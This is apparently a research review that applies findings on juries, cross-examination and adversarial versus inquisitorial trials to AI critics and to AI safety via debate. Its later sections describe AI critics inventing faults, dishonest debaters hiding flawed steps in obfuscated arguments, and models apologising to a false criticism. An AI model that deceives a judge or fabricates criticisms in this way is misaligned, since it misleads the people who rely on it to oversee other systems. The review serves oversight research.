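Scobie argues that researchers should not call an opposing expert ineffective just because the expert makes jurors sceptical. If a whole method is unreliable, jurors should trust it less in every case and don't need to tell good examples from bad. This seems right, and it applies to AI critics on some tasks. For instance, Deng and colleagues' AI reviewers did not receive the figures in the papers they reviewed, so readers should distrust any comment they made about what a figure shows. But people can only target their distrust this way if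 they know which kinds of comment are unreliable. Scobie's main experiments measured trust in a method that was unreliable throughout, so they cannot show whether the same opposing expert would have damaged trust in a reliable method.

### Cross-examination

An AI critic is in some ways more like a cross-examining lawyer than an opposing expert, because it attacks someone else's work without having to defend any of its own. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) showed how much harm an unsupported attack can do. Students read an account of a rape trial in which the cross-examiner sometimes began with a question that cast doubt on the credibility of the psychological expert or the alleged victim. The witness then admitted or denied the accusation, or the opposing lawyer objected and the cross-examiner withdrew the question.

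The students found the expert less credible after the attacking question, whatever the response. The same kind of question had no effect on the victim's credibility. Austin suggests that the students may have felt able to judge the victim's testimony for themselves, but relied on cues to judge the expert's. Of the jury experiments, this is the closest to a hallucinated critique, since an unfounded accusation did lasting damage. It suggests that a reply from the AI model that wrote the answer might not fully undo the effect of a false criticism. However, the question was about the expert as a person, and readers may more easily dismiss a false claim about a particular line of code once they have been shown that it is wrong.

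Other experiments tested cross-examination that explains what is wrong with the research. Krauss and Sales (2001) studied testimony about how dangerous an offender was likely to be. Attacking the content of the expert's prediction lowered jurors' estimates of that danger more than attacking the expert's general credibility. But the researchers did not vary the quality of the prediction, so the result could be a scepticism effect, in which jurors discount sound and unsound testimony alike.

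Experiments that varied the quality of the research had mixed results. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) varied construct validity, which is how well a study measures what it is supposed to measure. Cross-examination about the research methods did not help jurors tell good studies from bad ones, and they relied on other cues. Austin and Kovera later tried a more extensive cross-examination on a simpler flaw, a missing control group. Jurors who heard it rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one. Other jurors heard only an attack on the expert's credentials. Austin first reports that they rated both studies equally highly, but later that they rated the flawed one somewhat lower. In either case, the difference in ratings was larger among jurors who heard the flaw named.

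This benefit did not extend to flaws that were harder to detect. For the dissertation, Austin filmed a civil trial in which an expert testified about an intelligence test. In some versions, the test did not give very consistent results, or the examiner's expectations could have influenced the scores. A cross-examination that explained these problems did not help jurors recognise them, whether the questions came from a lawyer or from the trial judge, who is neutral.

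Lawyers may not ask such questions. In Austin's other study, 95 lawyers read about a similar test and rated it lower when it was less consistent, but they did not write questions that would have exposed the problem to a jury. A 2019 paper by Austin (now publishing as Chorn) and Kovera found that judges, lawyers and jurors were all largely insensitive to differences in scientific quality, according to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

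Together, these experiments suggest that naming a flaw helps when jurors can understand it without special training, such as the lack of a comparison group. But a false criticism, like the one about sets in the name program, can be just as easy to understand.

### Neutral experts and joint testimony

If jurors distrust opposed experts because each side has hired its own, changing who chooses the experts or how they testify might help. A court can appoint an expert. It can also use concurrent testimony, informally called "hot tubbing", in which the two sides' experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about the disagreements and question each other. Some courts in Australia and Canada use concurrent testimony, but according to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016), Australian courts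 do not use it in jury trials.

*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) tested court-appointed experts and concurrent testimony on 150 potential jurors in an insanity case. Neither changed the verdicts. Concurrent testimony made experts who favoured the defence seem more credible, but did not help jurors understand the testimony. Whatever the format, jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected how well they understood the testimony, what they thought of the experts and how they voted. The study did not compare sound testimony with flawed testimony, so it doesn't show whether either format makes jurors more sensitive to quality. It suggests that a friendlier conversation between experts can make one of them more persuasive without making the jury better informed.

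Concurrent testimony might still improve what jurors hear if it made the experts less partisan. In *Testing the waters*, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible, as experts for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Some of them wrote a joint report with an opposing expert before they testified. Prosecution experts rated the defendant as much more responsible than defence experts did, and writing a joint report did not shrink this gap.

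Prosecution and defence experts' average ratings of the defendant's responsibility differed by 1.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.67). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 97% of prosecution experts would have rated the defendant as more responsible than the average defence expert did. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 48 of the original 93 participants stayed until the testimony. The researchers also sorted participants by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, so the gap may partly come from those attitudes rather than from the side they worked for.

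A developer can avoid assigning sides by asking two AI critics whether an answer is right instead of telling one to attack it. But this would not remove a slant the critics acquired in training.

### Mock trials and correct verdicts

Most of these experiments used short transcripts or films, and many measured the views of individuals who had not discussed the case with other jurors. Many participants were students. Austin points out that psychology students may have learned about research methods, which could make them better than ordinary jurors at noticing a missing control group.

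The lack of known correct verdicts is harder to overcome. Hans gives the example of lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, in which experts disagreed about whether it had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. Researchers have tried to get around this by asking trial judges how they would have decided the same cases. In a classic American study, the judge agreed with the jury in 78% of both criminal and civil cases. But Hans notes that trial judges often understand science no better than jurors do, so both may agree on the wrong verdict.

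In the experiments on flawed research, the researchers know whether the expert's study is sound. But jurors who recognise a flaw may reasonably convict because of other evidence, so an unchanged verdict is not always a mistake. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by giving one side's expert strong research and the other's weak research, and varying which side has which. *Individual versus group decision making* describes a mock-jury experiment that used this design so that the researchers could score verdicts for "accuracy".

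An experiment can also find no effect because of its design. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that the quality of a study's methods did not affect how guilty people thought a defendant was, but it cautions against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court. All the research in its case summaries pointed to innocence, there was no other evidence to weigh it against, and a single question about guilt may have been too crude to pick up small changes.

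In some real cases, DNA tests later show that a convicted person was innocent. Scobie cites a review of trials that ended in wrongful convictions, in which 60% of 137 prosecution experts had misrepresented data or drawn unsupported conclusions. Bad testimony is therefore common in trials that end in wrong verdicts, but to estimate how often it causes them, researchers would also need to know how common it is in trials that end in correct convictions.

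### Adding a second AI critic

A developer could add a second AI critic to challenge the first one's criticisms. If people respond as Levett and Kovera's jurors seem to have done, they will believe fewer of the criticisms, whether true or false. This would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The critic from the earlier example, which flagged 80% of faulty answers and 15% of sound ones, shows when this would help. The table gives the number of errors in 1,000 answers if the judge rejects an answer only when the judge finds a criticism believable.

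| | 10% of answers faulty | 50% of answers faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge believes every criticism | 155 | 175 |
| Scepticism: judge believes 80% of all criticisms | 144 | 240 |
| Sensitivity: judge believes all true criticisms and 80% of false ones | 128 | 160 |
| Judge ignores the critic | 100 | 500 |

When a tenth of the answers are faulty, scepticism prevents 27 false alarms and adds 16 misses. When half are faulty, it prevents only 15 false alarms and adds 80 misses. More generally, if the critic flags *T* faulty answers and *F* sound ones, and the share of criticisms the judge believes falls by *d*, the number of errors changes by

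*d* × (*T* − *F*).

Scepticism therefore reduces errors only if the critic flags more sound answers than faulty ones, and in that case the judge would do even better to ignore the critic altogether, as the left-hand column shows. If the critic flags more faulty answers than sound ones, any general loss of trust makes the verdicts worse. So a second critic that only makes people sceptical can never beat the better of two simpler options, believing the first critic or switching it off. This assumes that misses and false alarms are equally harmful and that the judge can't tell true criticisms from false ones.

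People may respond to AI critics with more sensitivity than jurors have shown to experts. Neither critic is paid by one side, and a judge can usually reread the answer and check the disputed line, whereas jurors can't rerun an expert's study. These differences may not matter much if the judge lacks the time or knowledge to check. Testing this would require showing people both sound and faulty answers, with and without the second critic.

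## Experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Even with a second critic, the critics still control what the judge hears. Courts face the same problem with opposing lawyers, and some legal systems deal with it by having a neutral official collect the evidence. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have compared this inquisitorial procedure with adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties gather and present the evidence.

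### Who gathers and presents the evidence

In a typical American or English trial, each side investigates the case, chooses its witnesses and challenges the other side's evidence, while the trial judge or jury mostly listens. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, contrasts this with the usual procedure in continental Europe, where the trial judge decides the order of the evidence, questions witnesses and can seek more evidence without a request from either side.

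Damaska's 1975 article *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes how the two procedures can get different testimony from the same witness. A continental judge asks the witness to tell the whole story, then asks questions, and then lets the parties add theirs. Under adversarial procedure, a lawyer often prepares the witness in advance and asks narrow questions in court, so facts that neither side wants to discuss may never come out.

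Both procedures have psychological drawbacks. A continental judge has to read the case file to ask sensible questions, and may form a theory early and then be more receptive to evidence that fits it. Jurors can put off forming a theory for longer, but they can't ask questions to clear up their confusion. A rater who only reads a critic's comments is in the jurors' position, while one who can question the critic and run the program is more like the continental judge.

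Most of the experiments exaggerate the contrast between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Procedural Justice*, a 1977 book review, point out that European lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses, and that some American judges firmly control their trials. They call the most extreme inquisitorial conditions in the early experiments parodies of real courts. The experiments are therefore more useful for learning what happens when one feature changes, such as who presents the facts, than for ranking legal systems.

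### Two presenters and a biased judge

Defenders of adversarial procedure argue that it stops judges from making up their minds too soon. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this in 1972. They asked students to decide whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. The students heard 50 short factual statements, 25 suggesting that he had and 25 that he had not. In the adversarial version, a "prosecutor" read out the damaging statements and a "defence" lawyer the favourable ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out both sets, one after the other.

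To make half of the students expect guilt, the researchers first read them a series of similar cases in which the action was usually unlawful. These biased students found the man guilty more often when one person presented the facts than when two did. The difference was largest halfway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements. Among the other students, the number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts.

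Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect a partisan to be slanted and discount what it says, but are less critical of a presenter they assume to be balanced. If so, raters may examine a critic's comments less carefully when it looks like a neutral assistant than when they know its job is to attack the answer. The experiment can't show whether this wariness helps people resist false statements, because the students apparently had to take all 50 statements as true.

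One of Damaska's main objections is that the students did not have to work out what had happened, only whether the stated facts amounted to a crime, so the task was more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. There was also no correct verdict to check against, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. Damaska accepts that a procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce wrongful convictions, but says it would not necessarily reduce the total number of errors.

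Economic models differ on whether competition between the parties can remove a judge's bias. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) reviews three. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive judge can learn all the relevant facts if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Froeb and Kobayashi found in 1996 that the same could hold for a biased jury. But in 2000, Farmer and Pecorino modeled the bias differently and found that competition did not remove it and could make it worse.

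More evidence can dilute a fixed bias, but it doesn't help when the judge misjudges each new piece in the same direction. Suppose each side has 10 equally strong facts, and the jury's bias counts as 5 extra facts for the prosecution. The prosecution then has 15 of 25 facts, or 60% of the total weight. If each side presents 100 facts instead, the prosecution's share falls to 51%. But if the jury's bias is to count every prosecution fact twice, the prosecution's share is 67% whether each side presents 10 facts or 100.

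The models by Milgrom and Roberts and by Froeb and Kobayashi also assume that the judge can verify whatever the parties report, so a party can withhold facts but can't invent them. A hallucinated critique breaks this assumption whenever the judge can't check it.

### How a weak case distorts the evidence

In the 1972 experiment, the researchers decided which facts the students would hear. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) let advocates search for the facts. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar tavern case. The students had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed affected their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the person deciding the case.

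Half of the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The others were neutral. They had no financial interest in the verdict and were instructed to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student whether the opponent was partisan or neutral. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

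Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought an average of 26 facts and neutral students about 20. When more of the facts favoured their side, the difference was not significant.

The researchers then paired students to see what evidence a judge would have received. In the table, A is one of the two parties. The 64% is 100% minus the 36%, since the researchers tested only one uneven split when both lawyers were partisan.

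| Share of the facts found that favoured A | Share presented, both lawyers neutral | Share presented, only A's lawyer partisan | Share presented, both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Neutral lawyers reported the facts in about the proportions they had found. When only one lawyer was partisan, the evidence always shifted towards that lawyer's side. When both lawyers were partisan, balanced evidence stayed balanced, but a one-sided case looked more balanced than it was.

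The number of facts the partisans bought explains most of this last effect. When partisans faced each other, those with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average and those with the strong case bought 17. A quarter of the facts favoured the weak side, so it would have had about 6.9 favourable facts and the strong side about 12.8. If each side had presented only its favourable facts, the weak side would have supplied 35% of the total, close to the reported 36%. If both sides had bought the same number of facts, the weak side's share would have been 25%, which accurately reflects the evidence.

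The extra searching did not give the judge more information overall. Pairs presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable differences between arrangements.

Lind and colleagues see an advantage in the distortion. If the first facts that lawyers find are unrepresentative by chance, adversarial procedure protects the side those facts disfavor. But they acknowledge that if the facts are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case. The experiment could not show which happens more often, because it had no fuller set of facts for comparison and nobody reached a verdict.

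Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the law students, who had only one case each. A busy lawyer might neglect or settle a weak case and spend the time on one with better prospects. AI critics don't have this reason to give up. A critic told to attack a sound answer has a weak case, but if it can keep searching until it has a few plausible complaints, the judge may doubt the answer more than is warranted. A developer could give the critic and the defender equal time to search, which would have removed most of the distortion among the law students. But equal time would not help if the critic used it to invent faults.

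Partisans slanted the evidence slightly less when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues measured each student's slant on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). Partisans averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against another partisan. The researchers suggest that strongly motivated students misread some unfavourable facts as favourable and so presented them by mistake. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that lawyers who expect the other side to reveal a damaging fact may mention it first to reduce its impact, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record.

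Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, reach a similar conclusion in an economic model where parties can misrepresent the evidence at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone, because an arbiter who hears two accounts gives less weight to each, so the parties gain less by exaggerating. The model assumes that falsifying evidence is costly, but little discourages a language model from inventing a fault unless its training has penalised such inventions.

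### Interviews that change what witnesses report

The facts in these experiments stayed the same whoever presented them, but in real cases testimony can change before the judge hears it. Damaska argues that witnesses tend to adapt to what an interviewer seems to expect. They may fill gaps in their memory with details that suit the lawyer's case, and later sincerely believe they remember those details. In continental Europe, a lawyer who coaches a witness risks committing a crime.

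Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies with psychology students. The witnesses, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, watched a film of a fight. Another student then interviewed each witness, acting as either a lawyer for one side or a neutral lawyer. A week after the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

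In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slanted testimony affected how people who knew nothing about the interviews saw the facts and who they thought was responsible. However, partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves a willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own client.

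Sheppard and Vidmar think trained lawyers would have a greater effect than students, but they note that real trials may have safeguards that the simulation lacked. For example, cross-examination could expose a lawyer's influence, although witnesses would find it hard to admit to a change they hadn't noticed.

This problem is less serious when an AI critic discusses a fixed text, because the judge can compare a quotation with the original. It could matter when a critic questions another model and reports that model's replies, since the wording of the questions may influence the answers.

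Advocates can also convince themselves. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions about the case were substantially biased towards that side, and an attempt to correct the bias did not remove it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that an adversarial role distorts both how people interpret evidence and what they believe about the case. Advocates may therefore not know when they are misleading a judge. If a language model is similar, assigning it a side in a prompt might affect its assessment of the answer as well as its arguments.

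### Satisfaction with a procedure

Thibaut and Walker also studied which procedure people preferred. In a simulated trial for business espionage, both the accused and the observers preferred the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose adversarial procedure from several that the researchers described. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker claimed that adversarial procedure was more popular and also better for establishing the facts and combating bias. The preference studies support only the claim about popularity.

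To find the reasons behind the preference, Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, put 99 male students, who believed they were innocent, through one of four procedures. Compared with a trial that had a single neutral investigator, defendants were significantly more satisfied only when there were two lawyers, one of whom was on their side and had been chosen by them. For observers, only the number of lawyers made a significant difference. Both groups also liked the procedure more when the verdict was innocent. Latour suggests that people value the opportunity to present evidence.

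None of these ratings measure whether a procedure leads to correct verdicts. A losing party may accept a verdict more readily after a full hearing, which matters in court, but an AI critic doesn't need to accept the verdict. Raters might also enjoy an exchange between two AI systems and feel well informed by it while making as many errors as before.

### Facts that one side wants to hide

To measure accuracy, researchers need disputes in which they know who should win. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) created such disputes in a laboratory. They called the party who deserved to win "Mr. Right" and the other "Mr. Wrong". Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit his case and so had a reason to conceal it. A third participant, the referee, decided how to divide the stake.

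In the adversarial version, the two parties chose which facts to present and how, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled both the search for facts and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

The better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact, inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what the fact was, adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

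A hypothetical dispute over a used car shows why this might happen. Suppose the seller knows that the brakes failed an inspection. A buyer who has never heard of the inspection doesn't know what to ask, and under adversarial procedure, nobody else is allowed to ask. Under inquisitorial procedure, a neutral referee knows just as little at first but can question the seller and follow up on evasive replies. Now suppose the buyer has found a receipt from the garage. The buyer has a lead and a strong reason to pursue it, but under inquisitorial procedure can only answer the referee's questions, and the referee might never ask about the garage.

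This suggests that the better protocol for AI critics depends on who can see the basis for a criticism. The model that wrote the name program can see the same code as its critic, so it should be able to rebut the false criticism about sets. If a critic instead cites a document that only it has read, the other model may be unable to rebut the criticism. A judge who can demand the document and question the critic about it would then be more useful than an opposing model.

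### What a judge can learn from silence

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses an economic model to compare an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who only listens to the parties. In the model, adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage arises in disputes where neither side proves its case, because the arbitrator can draw conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence.

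In a much simpler illustration of this idea, two parties, A and B, are equally likely to be in the right. Neither can fake a proof. When in the right, A can prove it 80% of the time and B only 40% of the time.

In 10% of all disputes, A is in the right but has no proof, and in 30%, B is in the right but has no proof. Neither party therefore proves anything in 40% of disputes, and B is in the right in three quarters of these. The arbitrator should put the burden of proof on A, the party who usually has proof, and decide for B whenever A fails to provide it. This rule gives the wrong result only in the 10% of disputes where A is in the right but has no proof.

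An arbitrator who investigates alone and is as well informed as the average party discovers the truth 60% of the time. In the remaining 40% of disputes, the arbitrator has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is 20%. If *a* and *b* are the parties' chances of being able to prove a good case, the error rates are

adversarial: ½ × (1 − the larger of *a* and *b*)

inquisitorial: ½ × (1 − the average of *a* and *b*).

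The larger of two different numbers always exceeds their average, so the adversarial arbitrator makes fewer errors unless the parties are equally well informed.

In a working-paper version, Shin traces the result to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. Similarly, in the illustration, if *b* is 40%, raising *a* from 20% to 40% leaves the adversarial error rate at 30%, but raising it from 40% to 60% cuts the error rate to 20%. An investigating arbitrator benefits equally from each improvement. On this reasoning, one very well-informed party can be better than two moderately informed ones, provided the arbitrator knows which party is better informed.

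The advantage disappears if the arbitrator doesn't draw the right conclusion from silence. Under adversarial procedure, an arbitrator who tossed a coin to settle unresolved disputes would also be wrong 20% of the time, and one who split the stake equally would give the deserving party only half.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000; published in a journal in 2004) tested Shin's prediction with data from the laboratory disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. In these disputes, inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones, the opposite of what Shin's model predicts. The referees did not reason about silence as the model assumes. The adversarial referees were also more likely to divide the stake equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) had predicted.

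An equal split is a natural response to two conflicting stories when neither party has proved anything, but it rewards a party for creating doubt. With more practice, the referees might have learned to interpret silence, though jurors' confusion about the burden of proof suggests that an explanation alone would not have been enough.

A judge could use the same reasoning with an AI critic. The critic in the earlier examples flagged 80% of faulty answers and 15% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the critic will leave 785 unflagged, of which 20 are faulty. An unflagged answer therefore has about a 2.5% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for all answers. If a developer forces the critic to object to every answer, the judge loses this information. The judge can recover some of it by treating a vague or trivial objection from a capable critic as a sign that it found nothing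 better, but not if the critic invents a serious fault.

### The most extreme evidence or the average

In Shin's model, the parties are useful because the court can learn from their silence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, focus on how a court combines the evidence it receives. The parties are better informed, but an ideal inquisitorial court is neutral. An adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages all the evidence. They find that neither method is always better.

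This may be surprising, because an average uses all the evidence while the midpoint between two extremes ignores most of it. The figures below illustrate this with a hypothetical court that estimates a quantity whose true value is 0 from ten readings, each with a random error. The variance is the average squared distance between the court's estimate and the truth, so a lower variance is better.

| | Midpoint of the two extremes | Average of all ten |
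|---|---|---|
| Variance when every reading between −1 and 1 is equally likely | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Variance when readings follow a bell curve with variance 1 | about 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Typical shift if an invented reading of 3 replaces the highest in the first case | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

In the first case, readings can't fall outside fixed limits. The highest and lowest of the ten will usually be close to those limits, so the point halfway between them is a very good estimate. A bell curve has no fixed limits, and the most extreme readings vary a lot from one set to another. The average is then better, because the readings in the middle help to balance them.

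In the last row, one side lies by replacing the highest reading with 3. The highest of ten honest readings between −1 and 1 is about 0.82 on average, so the lie adds about 2.18 to one reading. This moves the midpoint by half that amount and the average by only a tenth of it. Collecting more honest evidence doesn't protect the midpoint. With 100 readings, the same lie would move the average by about 0.02 but the midpoint still by about 1.

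An opponent can prevent most of this damage by exposing the invented reading. If the court then discards it and uses the next-highest reading, the midpoint is only about 0.09 lower than it would have been with all ten honest readings. But if the inquisitorial court never detects the invented reading, the opponent has to expose it about 87% of the time for the midpoint to shift as little on average as the mean does. Fabrication is therefore most harmful under a procedure that relies on each side's best point, unless the other side can reliably expose it.

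Raters of AI answers often resemble the adversarial court, because one serious fault can decide the rating. A program that deletes the user's files is unacceptable even if the critic also makes nine true compliments about its layout, so raters can't simply average the critic's comments. It makes more sense for them to check the most serious criticism before letting it decide the rating.

### When the judge can't tell which account is better

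Both sides may interpret the same genuine evidence differently. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which everyone knows the facts and each side offers an explanation of them. The explanations imply different amounts of damages, and the court tries to choose the explanation that fits the evidence better.

If the court can always tell which of two explanations fits the evidence better, both sides will offer the one that fits best. A party that exaggerates lets its opponent win with a more believable explanation that still favours the opponent. The court then reaches the right result by choosing between two partisans, even if it could not have interpreted the evidence alone.

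If the court sometimes makes mistakes, however, exaggeration can pay. An extreme explanation wins less often but brings a bigger reward when it does. In the model, the plaintiff's chance of winning is

*P*^λ ÷ (*P*^λ + *D*^λ),

where *P* and *D* measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's explanations fit the evidence, and λ (lambda) measures how well the court can tell them apart. When λ is 0, the court might as well toss a coin.

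For example, suppose the evidence best supports damages of $100, which the defendant proposes, and the plaintiff asks for $200 with an explanation that fits the evidence only a quarter as well. The table shows the result if neither party changes position, although in the full model both would adjust their claims to the court's ability.

| How well the court can tell the explanations apart | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Average award |
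|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 50% | $150 |
| Moderately (λ = 1) | 20% | $120 |
| Better (λ = 2) | 6% | $106 |
| Perfectly | 0% | $100 |

In the second row, the plaintiff usually loses, but the average award is still 20% too high. Froeb and colleagues find that when the two sides' positions are asymmetrical, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme explanation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing explanations or as the evidence grows.

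An AI critic that calls a harmless line of code a security hole takes an extreme position of this kind. Most raters may dismiss the claim, but if the few who believe it give the answer the lowest possible mark, the average rating will still fall. Extra evidence would help only if it were genuine, because the parties in the model can distort what the facts mean but cannot add false ones.

In Parisi's model, too, the value of adversarial procedure depends on the judge's ability, and the model also accounts for the procedure's costs. Parties spend less on litigation when the court gives more weight to evidence it has gathered itself. But the court should rely more on the parties when it examines their evidence closely, and less when it is efficient at gathering and evaluating evidence itself.

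## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

Debate relies on AI models to expose each other's false claims, much as one side in a trial can prevent most of the harm from invented evidence by exposing it. Irving and colleagues expect honesty to win because a debater who makes a false claim has to defend it at every point, while the opponent needs to find only one where the defence fails.

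Suppose one debater defends an answer that rests on an argument with hundreds of steps, too many for a judge to check. The opponent names a step that seems wrong. The first debater defends it with a few smaller steps, the opponent attacks one of these, and they continue until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. The judge never reads most of the argument, but a debater who has hidden a false step can expect the opponent to attack it, so arguing honestly is the safer strategy.

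Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, debate lets a judge who can do only quick checks answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. They also tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The program recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. The dishonest debater could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment did not test made-up claims like those in a hallucinated critique. They described debate in ordinary language as only a proposal, because they had not yet tested it with people.

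### What it takes to expose a false criticism

The critic of the name program objected that Python sets have no guaranteed order. In a debate, the model that wrote the program could reply that the last line returns a list and that the program uses the set only to look up names. The rater could check this by reading a few lines.

Three things have to happen for the reply to work. The model has to recognise that the criticism is false, instead of apologising and rewriting the program. It has to point to something the rater can check. The rater then has to understand the reply and give it more weight than the criticism. Kassin's experiment with an unfounded attack on an expert witness suggests that a bare denial may not achieve this. If each step happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, debate would expose only about half of all false criticisms (0.8³ = 0.51).

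Refuting a false claim can also take far more work than making it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of computing steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion, while a polynomial number such as 50² is only 2,500. The paper presents protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

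### Flaws that nobody can find

The main theoretical worry is the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which Beth Barnes described in December 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument in which every step looks plausible but the conclusion is false. The opponent can be sure that some step is wrong without knowing which. If one of 100 steps is flawed and the opponent challenges one at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. The rest of the time, the dishonest debater defends a sound step and looks honest. Questioning the dishonest debater may not help, since it may not know where the flaw is either.

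No simple rule solves this problem. A judge who rejects every long argument that an opponent calls flawed will let dishonest opponents defeat sound arguments, but accepting every long argument unless the opponent can locate the flaw will let obfuscated arguments through. An AI critic could produce an obfuscated argument by accident. For example, it might reason through forty steps about how the parts of a large program interact and wrongly conclude that private data can leak. The model that wrote it might have good evidence that the program is safe and still be unable to identify the faulty step.

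*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses one response, prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. If the second debater estimates that each of 100 independent steps is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The second debater can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw, and the first has to say which estimate is wrong. The method's guarantee covers only stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

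*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* suggests letting a debate end undecided. This would deny the obfuscating debater a win, but a debater with a losing case could then aim for a draw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still list a solution to obfuscated arguments, along with good human input, among the things debate needs before developers could use it to argue that a very powerful AI system is safe.

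These protocols tightly control what each debater can do, but experiments with people have mostly used free-form debate, in which the debaters argue as they like in ordinary language. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format.

### Early experiments

In two experiments published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard reading-comprehension questions and showed some of them an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments.

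Michael and colleagues had more success when they hid the text from the judge. Two human debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Without help, the judge would have had to guess between two answers. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage. Julian Michael cautions in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the result comes from a single domain.

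In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated before human judges, who answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help. They were also more accurate and better calibrated than judges who heard a single consultant. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, presumably because the honest debater benefited more than the dishonest one.

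In both experiments, software marked the quotations that came from the story. As with the pixels, a dishonest debater could select evidence but not fabricate it without the judge noticing. When a critic describes a bug in its own words, the judge has no similar marking to show which details are made up.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

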